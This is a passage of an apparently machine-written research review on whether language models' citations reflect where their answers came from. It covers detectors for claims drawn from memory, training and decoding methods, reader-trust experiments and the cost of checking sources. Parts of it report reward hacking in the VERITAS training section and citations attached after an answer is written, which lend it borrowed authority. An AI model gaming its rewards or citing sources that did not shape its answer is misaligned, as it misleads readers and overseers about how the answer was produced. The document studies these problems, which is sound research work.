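Even a detector that ranks claims fairly well may produce too many false warnings to be useful. Its usefulness depends on its precision (the share of flagged claims that came from memory) and on how much harm false warnings and missed claims each do. This precision is unrelated to ALCE's citation precision.

Let the cost of a false flag be 1, and let c be the cost of missing a claim from memory. A correct flag saves c, and a false flag costs 1. With precision p, the average gain from each flag is:

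p × c − (1 − p) × 1 = p(1 + c) − 1

Flagging is worthwhile only if this is positive, so the break-even precision is:

p > 1/(1 + c)

If the two errors are equally harmful, c is 1 and more than half the flags must be right. If a miss is five times as harmful as a false flag, flagging does as much good as harm when one flag in six is right.

A hypothetical detector catches 60% of claims that come from memory and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. If 82 out of 1,000 claims come from memory, which is close to the rate for Qwen2.5-7B in the substitution test, the detector flags about 49 of those and about 184 of the other 918. Its precision is 49 out of 233, or 21%.

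| Cost of a miss | Precision needed | Saved by correct flags | Cost of false flags | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 50% | 49 | 184 | −135 |
| c = 3 | 25% | 147 | 184 | −37 |
| c = 5 | 17% | 245 | 184 | +61 |

Flagging breaks even at a c of about 3.7. The detector catches most of the claims from memory and wrongly flags only a fifth of the claims from the passages, but claims from the passages are so much more common that the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones. With the same error rates and c at 1, flagging would be worthwhile only if more than a quarter of all claims came from memory.

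The real detectors gave similar results. When a miss and a false flag counted equally, Abbas and colleagues found that no level of flagging helped any of their six models on ASQA. The highest precision was 45%, on Qwen2.5-14B, where one in five of the scored claims came from memory. When a miss counted three times as much as a false flag, flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32.1% for that model, 7.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but did not reduce it for the other three. The largest reduction was 46%, for Qwen2.5-14B, when a miss counted five times as much as a false flag and 35% of claims were flagged.

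If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, Abbas and colleagues are therefore right that the detector is not accurate enough to act on. Their conclusion is less clear if a miss is worse. They note that a false flag only sends a reader to check a sound citation, while a miss leaves a false account of the claim's origin in place. The right value of c depends on the use. Missing a claim that came from memory may matter little if the claim is true and the cited passage supports it, but much more if the passage contradicts it and the reader never looks.

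A developer could also keep some false flags from reaching the reader by running a second automatic test on flagged claims before showing a warning. The detector needs only two passes through the model, one with the retrieved passages and one without, and generates no text. Abbas and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to regenerate an answer for the substitution test. A system could run the detector on every claim and the substitution test only on the claims it flags, though that test's limits would still apply.

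## Whether training and decoding methods make models follow and cite documents honestly

A developer can try to make the model produce fewer doubtful citations instead of flagging them. Some methods change the model's training, and others adjust its predictions or internal values while it writes.

### Rewarding correct answers

Developers train many search agents with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a question several times, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An agent that learns to find right answers might also learn to read its sources more carefully and cite them more faithfully.

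Khan and Bhuyan looked for this effect in Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the agents and the original model the same five passages per question and the same prompt, then ran the planted-phrase test on all four. To compare them, they used a difference-in-differences:

effect of training = attributable rate of the agent − attributable rate of the original model

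Each attributable rate is itself the difference between citations with and without the planted words. A negative result means the agent's citations were more faithful than the original model's. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Agent | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | −1.2 | +4.3 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ReSearch | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
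| R-Search | +0.7 | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

No agent improved detectably. The only statistically clear change was R-Search's 3.0-point rise on RAGTruth, which was no longer clear when Khan and Bhuyan counted citations anywhere in the answer.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, which is large when the original rates were between 3% and 15%. On Natural Questions, the 95% interval for the change with Search-R1 runs from −6.9 to +4.2 points, so training could have halved the original rate of 14%. The RAGTruth intervals are much narrower, so any improvement there was probably small.

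Khan and Bhuyan also stopped the agents from running their own searches, so that every model had the same evidence. This took the agents out of the setting they were trained for. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The experiment would not have shown any benefit that appears only when an agent chooses its own documents.

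Still, the lack of improvement is unsurprising, because training did not penalize these agents for citing the wrong passage. *RSAT* (2026) provides more direct evidence from models that answer questions about tables and cite the relevant cells. When the researchers removed the reward for faithfulness, Qwen 7B's faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117, while its answer score rose slightly, from 0.619 to 0.635.

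Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planted-phrase test to training, with a penalty whenever the citation moves to the altered passage, but they have not tried it. A model might escape the penalty by learning to ignore stray fragments at the ends of passages. The penalty also would not catch answers from memory whose citations do not move.

### Rewarding support

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces VERITAS, which adds two faithfulness rewards to Search-R1's training. One, weighted 0.05, is for written reasoning that a judge model rates as grounded in the text just retrieved. The other, weighted 0.02, is for final answers that appear in the reasoning just before them. The reward for a correct answer has a weight of 1.

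Across seven question sets, the version with only the first of these rewards raised the average score for grounded reasoning from 60.8% to 69.7%, and correct answers from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same judge gave the rewards and the grounding scores, so part of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. In a check of 100 examples, the judge agreed with one of the paper's authors 91% of the time.

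That version phased in the grounding reward after the first pass through the training data. When the researchers applied it from the start, grounding reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to encourage. But they don't show that the extra grounding was spurious, and accuracy was about the same as Search-R1's. There may just be a small trade-off between grounding and accuracy, in which case a developer who wants reasoning that people can check might prefer the more grounded version.

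Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, tested for such a trade-off with a system called CRAFT. The model receives a fixed set of documents, then writes a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning with citations, and an answer. It earns rewards for four things:

- using the required format
- giving the correct answer
- listing the documents that the dataset marks as relevant
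- passing a judge's checks that the reasoning follows the plan, cites only listed documents, leads to the answer and makes claims that the cited documents support

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B before training, after training without the judge's reward, and after training with all four rewards.

| Question set | Correct answers | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 35.8% → 51.5% → 53.1% | 58.5% → 82.0% → 83.9% |
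| HotpotQA | 56.5% → 62.5% → 64.1% | 83.3% → 94.8% → 96.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.9% → 76.5% → 78.2% | 76.9% → 94.7% → 96.8% |

Training for faithfulness did not reduce accuracy here. The 1.5B and 3B models also improved on both measures, but a 0.5B model failed at the task. Most of the 7B model's gains came without the judge's reward, which added just under two points to each measure on average. As with VERITAS, the same judge helped train the model and scored the results. Two human annotators agreed with the judge on 93% of the checks in a sample of 500 answers.

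Both systems compare pieces of text and don't test whether a document influenced the answer. A model that already remembers the answer can therefore get a full score by listing the right document and writing reasoning that fits it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, defining faithfulness as a property of the written reasoning without claiming that it reveals the computation behind the answer.

Rewarding models for supported answers can also encourage copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines rewards based on the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. A copied sentence is supported by definition, so models learn to copy instead of writing an answer. The paper proposes giving credit only for sentences the model writes itself. Copying is honest about where a sentence comes from, but the copied sentence may not answer the question.

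### Rewarding influence

Two other methods come closer to the causal condition in Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation. *SelfCite* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to choose citations, using a reward that depends on how much removing parts of the context changes the probability of the model's statement. The reward therefore needs no human labels or separate judge.

Like the removal-based detectors, this reward can miss a passage's influence when another passage contains the same fact or the model remembers it, so training gives little guidance in those cases.

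*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to report whether a passage influenced their answer. It determines whether a passage was influential by comparing the model's answers with and without the passage. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test, the untrained model attributed its answer to the passage in 98% of cases where the passage was influential and 65% of cases where it was not. After training, these rates were 86% to 92% and 21% to 38%, depending on the training run. A comparison method that used reinforcement learning for faithfulness did not change the untrained model's behaviour.

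This is the clearest improvement in honesty about origin among these methods, though it concerns a model's report about a passage, not its citations. The labels also count a document as influential only if the answer depended on it. A document that the model copied from can therefore count as having had no influence, as in the Berlin example. On a second test, RAMDocs, false documents influenced the answer in only five to eight cases, too few to measure the effect.

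### Contrasting predictions with and without documents

Developers can also shift a model towards its documents without retraining it. Context-aware decoding computes the model's scores for the next token twice, with and without the passages, and exaggerates the difference. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, give the formula:

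new score = (1 + α) × score with passages − α × score without passages

The scores are logits, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. If α is 1, this amounts to squaring the probability each token has with the passages, dividing by the probability it has without them, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model remembers that *Smokey and the Bandit* came out in 1977, but the passages say 1952. With invented probabilities, and treating each year as a single token, the calculation is:

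| Next token | Without passages | With passages | Before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 90% | 60% | 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 | 20% |
| 1952 | 10% | 40% | 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 | 80% |

The passages made 1952 more likely, but it became the top answer only after the contrast was applied. The same arithmetic can cause an error even when the passages agree with the model's original answer. Suppose the passages correctly give 1977 but also mention that the sequel came out in 1980. If this lowers the probability of 1977 from 98% to 85% and raises that of 1980 from 2% to 15%, the contrast gives 1980 a 60% probability, because it amplifies any change the passages cause, even one from a slight distraction.

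Zhou and colleagues' reconciliation decoding tries to avoid this by applying the contrast only when a small classifier predicts a conflict. The classifier examines how the model's attention is divided between the context and its own output, and the strength of the contrast depends on the same attention pattern. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B. NQ-Swap uses altered passages and counts the altered answer as correct.

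| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 67.4% | 88.6% | 47.2% |
| Context-aware decoding | 51.0% | 55.8% | 56.0% |
| AdaCAD | 65.2% | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Reconciliation decoding | 73.4% | 88.0% | 65.3% |

Context-aware decoding made the model follow altered passages more often but lowered its TriviaQA score by 33 points. Reconciliation decoding avoided nearly all of that loss, but it takes about twice as long as context-aware decoding and requires a trained classifier. With Llama-2-7B, accuracy fell by one to four points when the classifier was trained on one dataset and used on another.

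The 65.3% would be a good result if the altered passages corrected outdated knowledge. If they contained errors, it would mean the model repeated more of them. NQ-Swap is built from Natural Questions, so comparing the two columns gives a rough estimate of when the method helps. It gains 6.0 points with ordinary passages but raises the share of altered answers by 18.1 points with false ones. If each of those additional altered answers replaced a correct one, the method would improve accuracy overall only when more than about 75% of passages were right. The threshold would be lower if some of them replaced answers that were already wrong.

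### Turning memory up or down

SPARK, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SPARK*, learns when to rely on memory. Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block, which researchers associate with stored facts. SPARK multiplies the block's output by a number α before passing it on:

α = 2 × σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the layer's current activations, w and b are learned values, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The multiplier can therefore range from 0, which turns the block off, to 2, which doubles its effect. It starts at 1, and training changes only w and b, not the model's own weights.

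About half the training examples pair a wrong memory with a correct document, and the rest pair a correct memory with a misleading document. The model is rewarded for matching the right answer in the required format. Li and colleagues call this a faithfulness reward, but it doesn't measure whether the document influenced the answer.

The table averages Qwen3-8B's F1 scores on six question sets. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer.

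| Document | Memory | Original model | With SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Wrong | Right | 40.5 | 52.0 |

SPARK made the model more resistant to wrong documents without making it worse at using correct ones. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 74.8% to 74.7%.

However, the "wrong" documents that Li and colleagues chose were passages close to the question that lacked the remembered answer, and they did not necessarily assert a false one. One question was which club based at Old Trafford Joe Ford played for, and the passage was about another footballer, Peter Ford. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B answered "Unknown" without SPARK and "Manchester United" with it. The second answer is correct, but the passage doesn't support it, so citing the passage would be wrong.

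SPARK also raised Qwen3-8B's scores on ConFiQA, which tests whether models follow a context that conflicts with their memory. Scores rose most on multi-step questions, from 21.3% to 30.3%. SPARK may therefore have learned to recognise whether a passage contains an answer more than whether that answer is true.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, instead gave users a manual control over how much a model relies on its memory or the context. They selected questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after reading a false passage. At one layer, they took the model's average activations without the passage and subtracted its average activations with the passage. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model reads a prompt pushes the model towards its memory, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the context.

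| Model | Gave the remembered answer, before and after steering to memory | Gave the passage's answer, before and after steering to context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

These results are for NQ-Swap. Steering also lowers accuracy when memory and context don't conflict. On four sets of questions that the unsteered model always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 81–98% when Lou and colleagues steered towards memory and to 86–92% when they steered towards context.

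Steering towards context also raised scores on retrieval tests. Scores rose by 5 to 20 points on RGB, which supplies deliberately false documents and gives models credit for following them. They rose by 1.1 to 2.5 points on CRAG, where retrieved passages may be long, outdated or only partly relevant. Most of the improvement therefore came from following planted falsehoods rather than from using ordinary search results well.

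None of these experiments measured citations. These methods change which answer a model gives, whereas Van Dort and Heuss changed how readily it cites. Making an answer follow the documents may help prevent citations that contradict the answer, but the model can still cite the wrong passage.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

In attribute-first generation, the system selects passages or quotations, then writes each sentence from the selection and cites it. Because it chooses the source first, it can't search for a passage to fit words it has already written, as happens in post-rationalization.

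But making a model select passages before it writes guarantees only the order of those steps. The model may already have arrived at an answer, and it could select only the passages that agree with that answer, then write a sentence that follows them perfectly. Even if another model writes the sentence from the selected text alone, it can add facts from its own memory.

CRAFT offers a limited test of this idea by comparing its usual format, which lists the selected documents before the reasoning, with a version that omits the list. With the list, the trained 7B model gave correct answers 0.3 to 1.6 points more often on the three question sets, and the share of answers judged faithful changed by −0.7 to +0.8 points. Naming the evidence first therefore made little difference to how well the reasoning matched it. However, the model could still see every document while it reasoned, so a stricter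 design that hid the unselected ones might have a larger effect. The list does give readers something definite to check the reasoning against.

### When the documents are wrong

Pham Van and Tran mention two answers that faithfully reported search results, one based on a joke in a forum thread and the other on a satirical article. A method that makes a model follow its documents more closely will make such answers more common unless it also helps the model recognise bad documents. A method's score on following documents is therefore a poor measure of its value without a second score for cases where the documents are wrong.

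Li and colleagues report both scores for SPARK, and Pham Van and Tran report both for the methods they tested on GRACE. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) also reports both for its training method, TRACE. With correct contexts, Qwen2.5-7B trained with TRACE reached 87% to 91% accuracy on three kinds of question, 6 to 16 points above a rival method. With wrong contexts, ordinary prompting scored 8% to 13%, lower than the model scored without documents. TRACE scored higher than ordinary prompting, by an amount that varied with the model and the kind of question.

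Zhou and colleagues compare conflicting and ordinary passages but count the passage's answer as correct in both. Lou and colleagues show that they can push a model toward the documents or toward what it already believes, but the user must decide which is right. To do so, the user needs an estimate of how reliable the documents are, which is the explicit prior that Pham Van and Tran argue for.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained only against misleading cues may learn to distrust all context. Its method adds matched examples with correct and irrelevant contexts, so a model that distrusts everything also loses reward.

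Training examples with sufficient and insufficient context have to be closely matched. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) studied training in which contexts with enough information to answer come from one dataset and contexts without it come from another. A model can then learn to answer or abstain by recognising the dataset, without checking whether the context is sufficient. Pairing the same question with both kinds of context removes that shortcut and gave the best results in most cases.

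Other parts of a model's training may work against these methods. Zahraei and colleagues found that direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, made models more likely to silently change a source's claim in a summary when the claim conflicted with their beliefs. Reasoning before writing the summary made the problem worse, and larger models were less faithful than smaller ones in the same family. A developer who trains a model to follow documents would therefore need to retest it after any later preference training.

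## Whether readers trust and check cited answers

No training method removes every doubtful citation, and those that remain are most likely to mislead readers who trust them without opening the page to see whether it supports the answer. Researchers have measured how much people say they trust cited answers, whether they would share them, and how often they look at the sources.

### How much trust citations add

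Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, paid 303 people to ask ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. They randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations per answer. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web page's address when hovered over. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 saw random addresses taken from other participants' questions.

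Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, politics and other traits, the researchers estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. They treated all 3,040 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten, so this result is less certain than their significance tests imply.

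Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment and registered their analysis plan in advance. They showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Participants rated how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased each answer was on a seven-point scale. The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged all five into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

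One group of 814 people saw plain AI answers without references, and other groups saw the same text with one change. The table shows the effect, in points, of each change.

| Change to the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Clickable references | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Presented as an ordinary search result, not AI | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| Colours marking how certain statements are | −0.157 | −0.179 |
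| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 |

To test whether chance could explain these effects, Li and Aral shuffled the group assignments 500 times. The effects of references remained statistically significant (p = 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing), but the effect of ordinary search results (0.043) did not.

References slightly raised stated trust and the intention to share. Trust rose by about 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with about 4% for valid citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different questions and displays, so it isn't clear why one effect was larger.

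In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues found even weaker effects. They showed 5,151 US users of AI a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Participants often trusted answers with source icons no more than answers without them, and any differences between the displays disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants could not open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment did not test whether being able to check them affects trust.

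Stated trust can also change without a matching change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool of the same name, which shows the evidence for each claim in an answer about research papers. The 26 participants reported trusting the model less with the tool than with a basic interface, but they did not rely on the model significantly less.

### When the citations are bad

Li and Aral also tested whether readers react to bad references. They made second versions of seven of the nine answers, replacing one reference with a broken link in five and with a link to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the reference group saw a mixture of altered and unaltered answers. A bad link lowered trust by 0.021 points and willingness to share by 0.008, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95% interval for trust runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so a bad link might cancel up to about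 half of the 0.091 points that references add.

The paper concludes that references induce trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". The experiment supports a somewhat weaker claim, because only one reference in each altered answer was changed, and a reader who opened any of the others would have found nothing wrong. It shows that people seldom react to one bad link among others, but not how they would react if every link were bad.

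In a more worrying case, which arose by accident, Google's answer about how governments fight inflation recommended more spending and lower taxes. Those are policies against deflation, and the answer cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral excluded it from their comparison of valid and invalid links because its reference was already wrong. Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which adding references clearly raised trust.

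Ding and colleagues found that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations, and that random citations lowered it by 0.27 points compared with valid ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.1 points over no citations. The abstract reports this as an increase, but it could easily be chance given the study's standard errors.

The 0.27-point difference is hard to explain. Participants could discover that a citation was random only by hovering over it, which they did for about one cited answer in ten. Those answers alone would have lowered the average by 0.27 points only if their ratings had fallen by nearly three points. But the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. People's trust in later answers also didn't detectably fall after they checked a random citation. Much of the difference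 may therefore be chance variation between the two groups of people, in which case the results agree with Li and Aral's.

### How often people look at the sources

Ding and colleagues recorded readers checking a citation in 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. They counted hovering over a citation as a check, so people read the sources less often than that. A reader who only hovers sees just the address, which can show that a page is about the wrong subject but not whether it supports the answer.

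Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, observed 12 undergraduates using nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The students asked each system assigned questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall or whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more to fight climate change. The researchers told them to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but did not mention the references.

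Rates of hovering and clicking stayed below 25% on every system, even though the students' task was to judge accuracy. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap", in which people accept answers without checking them. But a satisfied user may just like how an answer reads, and these students faced little consequence for being wrong. The ranking of the systems is also unreliable because there were only 12 participants.

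Click rates depend on the display as well as the reader. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), participants clicked citation badges about four times on average when they had to expand them to see the source, and about once or less in the other three layouts, which showed the source without a click. The extra clicks therefore aren't evidence of greater interest in checking.

#### Ordinary use

Three sources describe how often people follow links from AI answers outside the laboratory. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025 to count how often someone went straight from a page with an AI Overview to one of the Overview's first three cited links. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) counts visits from ChatGPT to other websites, using records from US desktop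 computers between October 2024 and July 2025. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file that lists how often people clicked links to particular pages.

Surveys rely on people's own accounts. In *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) cites a UK survey by Ipsos, and Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users of AI.

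| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to a page with an AI Overview that led to a cited source | About 1% |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT sessions that led to another website | 5.4% |
| MarTech | Displays of links to one popular page that led to a click | 0.69% |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users who say they click through to links | One in four |
| Warren and colleagues | AI users who say they verify answers some of the time | 94.7% |

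None of the three logged rates directly measures checking. Some ChatGPT sessions have no sources to open because they involve no web search, and a person may leave ChatGPT to use a tool or buy something. The leaked rate is per link, so an answer with ten such links would get a click up to about 7% of the time, although MarTech reports much lower rates for most other pages. Chapekis and colleagues collected the Overviews in April, so some may have cited different pages from the ones people saw in March. Still, all three sets of records suggest that people rarely open a cited source.

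The survey answers conflict with these records less than they seem to, because someone who checks one answer in a hundred can truthfully say that they sometimes verify. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, although they checked only 9.8% of the answers. People can also verify an answer without opening its sources, and a count of citation clicks would not include those checks. Looking up more information online was among the most common methods in Warren and colleagues' survey.

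Not clicking doesn't prove that a reader trusts the answer, since the question may not have mattered much or the reader may have dismissed the reply. But AI answers seem to reduce how much else people read. In a 2026 experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen with 1,065 desktop Chrome users, reported by PPC Land, showing an AI Overview reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8%. Those results may include pages that disagree with the Overview, so a reader who stops at the answer is less likely to notice if it cites only one side.

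The browsing records for Google and ChatGPT include nothing after July 2025, and habits may have changed since. Shi and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT was handling a fifth as many searches as Google by November 2026.

### Does checking lower trust?

Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. They had predicted this from the idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people would check when they already had doubts. But the check may also have caused the doubt, for instance by revealing an irrelevant address. A hard question could also both lower trust and prompt a check. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, because participants chose which answers to check.

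The researchers did assign the number of citations at random. Of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer, 59 checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. If checking greatly reduced trust, the group with five citations should have trusted its answers less, but its average trust was slightly higher. This is only weak evidence that checking does little harm to trust. The extra citations may have raised trust enough to hide the effect, and some of the recorded checks may have been accidental, since a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five citation numbers than over a single one.

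The same problem affects the result for random citations that people checked. Answers with these citations averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing the address may have removed any benefit of the citation, or the people who checked may have already doubted the answer. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would need to ask a randomly chosen half of readers to open a source before they rate the answer.

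### Borrowed authority

The valid citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment came from a Google search for pages relevant to GPT-4's finished answer. With this generate-then-retrieve design, the cited pages could not have influenced what GPT-4 wrote. Participants could not see the search, and the citations still raised their trust. A citation can therefore make readers trust an answer more even when the source had no part in producing it.

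This doesn't show that readers were wrong about where the answer came from. Some may have thought only that a relevant page existed and that they could open it. A small rise in trust would then be reasonable, since even a passage chosen for agreeing with an answer can be some evidence for it. We can't tell from the ratings whether trust rose too much, because 0.39 points on a ten-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular change in probability.

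Other readers do seem to draw conclusions about where an answer came from. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, several of whom took sources as a sign that the system had gathered supporting information. One said that a link makes it seem like "they actually went in and did research to formulate this answer". Eight interviews can't show how common this belief is or how much it contributes to trust.

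In none of these studies were readers told that an answer had come before its source. Researchers could test the effect of telling them by giving everyone the same answers and citations, and telling a random half that the system wrote each answer first and then searched for pages that agreed. If that half trusted the answers less, the difference would show how much readers' trust had depended on believing that the answers came from the sources. If not, readers might care only about whether the page supports the answer, or they might have ignored the notice. Li and Aral's explanation of how AI search works had almost no effect on average trust, so the researchers would also need to check that readers had understood what they were told.

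## Whether sources make errors cheaper to catch

Readers open few of the sources cited in AI answers, but a source may still save time for those who check. How much it helps depends on how long a check takes, how often readers check, and how likely a check is to reveal an error, and a source can improve one of these while making another worse.

### The cost of catching an error

Suppose an answer makes n claims, of which e are wrong. Readers check a share r of the claims without knowing which are wrong. Each check takes t minutes and exposes an error, if there is one, with probability d. On average:

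errors caught = e × r × d

time per error caught = (n × t) / (e × d)

The checking rate r is missing from the second formula because checking half as often halves both the time spent and the number of errors caught. Here are three cases with invented numbers, for an answer with 20 claims, two of them wrong:

| | Claims checked | Minutes per check | Chance of exposing an error | Errors caught | Minutes per error caught |
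|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 30% | 4 | 80% | 0.48 | 50 |
| Links | 10% | 2 | 80% | 0.16 | 25 |
| Links chosen to agree with the answer | 10% | 2 | 30% | 0.06 | 67 |

Ordinary links halve the time it takes to catch each error, but readers catch only a third as many. Readers with links spend 20 fewer minutes checking and miss 0.32 more errors, so the links are worth using if missing an error is less harmful than losing about an hour. With links chosen to agree with the answer, readers catch fewer errors and spend more time on each one.

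The harm in the second row comes entirely from readers checking 10% of claims instead of 30%. Readers who had links and still checked 30% would catch 0.48 errors in 12 minutes instead of 24. The size of that drop in checking is an assumption, and most laboratory studies can't test it because they stop participants from searching elsewhere. Participants without sources then have nothing to check against, so sources look more useful than they would be to someone who could use a search engine.

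Catching an error also creates work. In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who detects an AI error has to redo the task. If that takes 30 minutes, catching and fixing an error takes 80 minutes without sources and 55 with links, so links save about a third of the total time, compared with half of the checking time alone. The extra work gives a worker who won't suffer from a missed error a reason not to check closely.

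### Choosing which claims to check

The formulas assume that readers check claims at random, but a reader who can tell which claims look doubtful will do better. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review drafts by another AI. The reviewer caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. If each defective draft had one wrong line, a reviewer choosing lines at random would have caught 11% with one lookup and 33% with three.

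The reviewer's instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. When 5% of drafts are defective, skipping the check loses an expected 30 minutes per draft, and checking every line takes 27. With one well-chosen lookup, the expected total is about 23 minutes, including time lost to the errors it misses. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but a partial check can be worthwhile if the checker has some idea where to look.

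Citations might help reviewers decide which output they can skip. *The Checking Problem* (2026) estimated how much of an AI tool's output a regulated firm must review to keep errors within a set tolerance. The estimate was 100% for a plain tool, because reviewers couldn't tell from its output what was safe to skip. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the estimate to 49%, and errors stayed within the tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. The paper combined the two requirements, so the reduction can't be attributed to citations alone.

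People may read such cues differently. One AI user interviewed by Warren and colleagues said a confidence rating would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. People who read a cue the second way check less often, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Few studies measure whether people check an answer separately from the result of the check. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it, succeeding, and relying on it. All 18 studies they classify examined reliance, but only six examined verification. They conclude that checking takes less effort when sources are provided, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete without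 making it easier to evaluate.

### Links beside a wrong answer

The best evidence on ordinary links comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants didn't know that half of these answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the sources but not search the web.

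| What came with the answer | Rejected a wrong answer | Accepted a right answer | Minutes on a wrong answer | Minutes on a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 73.4% | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% | 1.44 | 1.30 |

Sources helped participants reject wrong answers and accept right ones, while explanations made them more likely to accept answers whether they were right or wrong. Even with sources, participants accepted most of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right.

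The table also gives a rough estimate of the extra time spent per additional error caught. Without explanations, sources added 0.50 minutes to each wrong answer and 0.19 to each right one, and raised the share of wrong answers rejected by 10 percentage points. When half the answers are wrong, that is about 7 minutes per additional error caught. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people behaved the same way, it would be about 22 minutes, because they would spend much more of the extra time on right answers.

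#### What happened when people clicked

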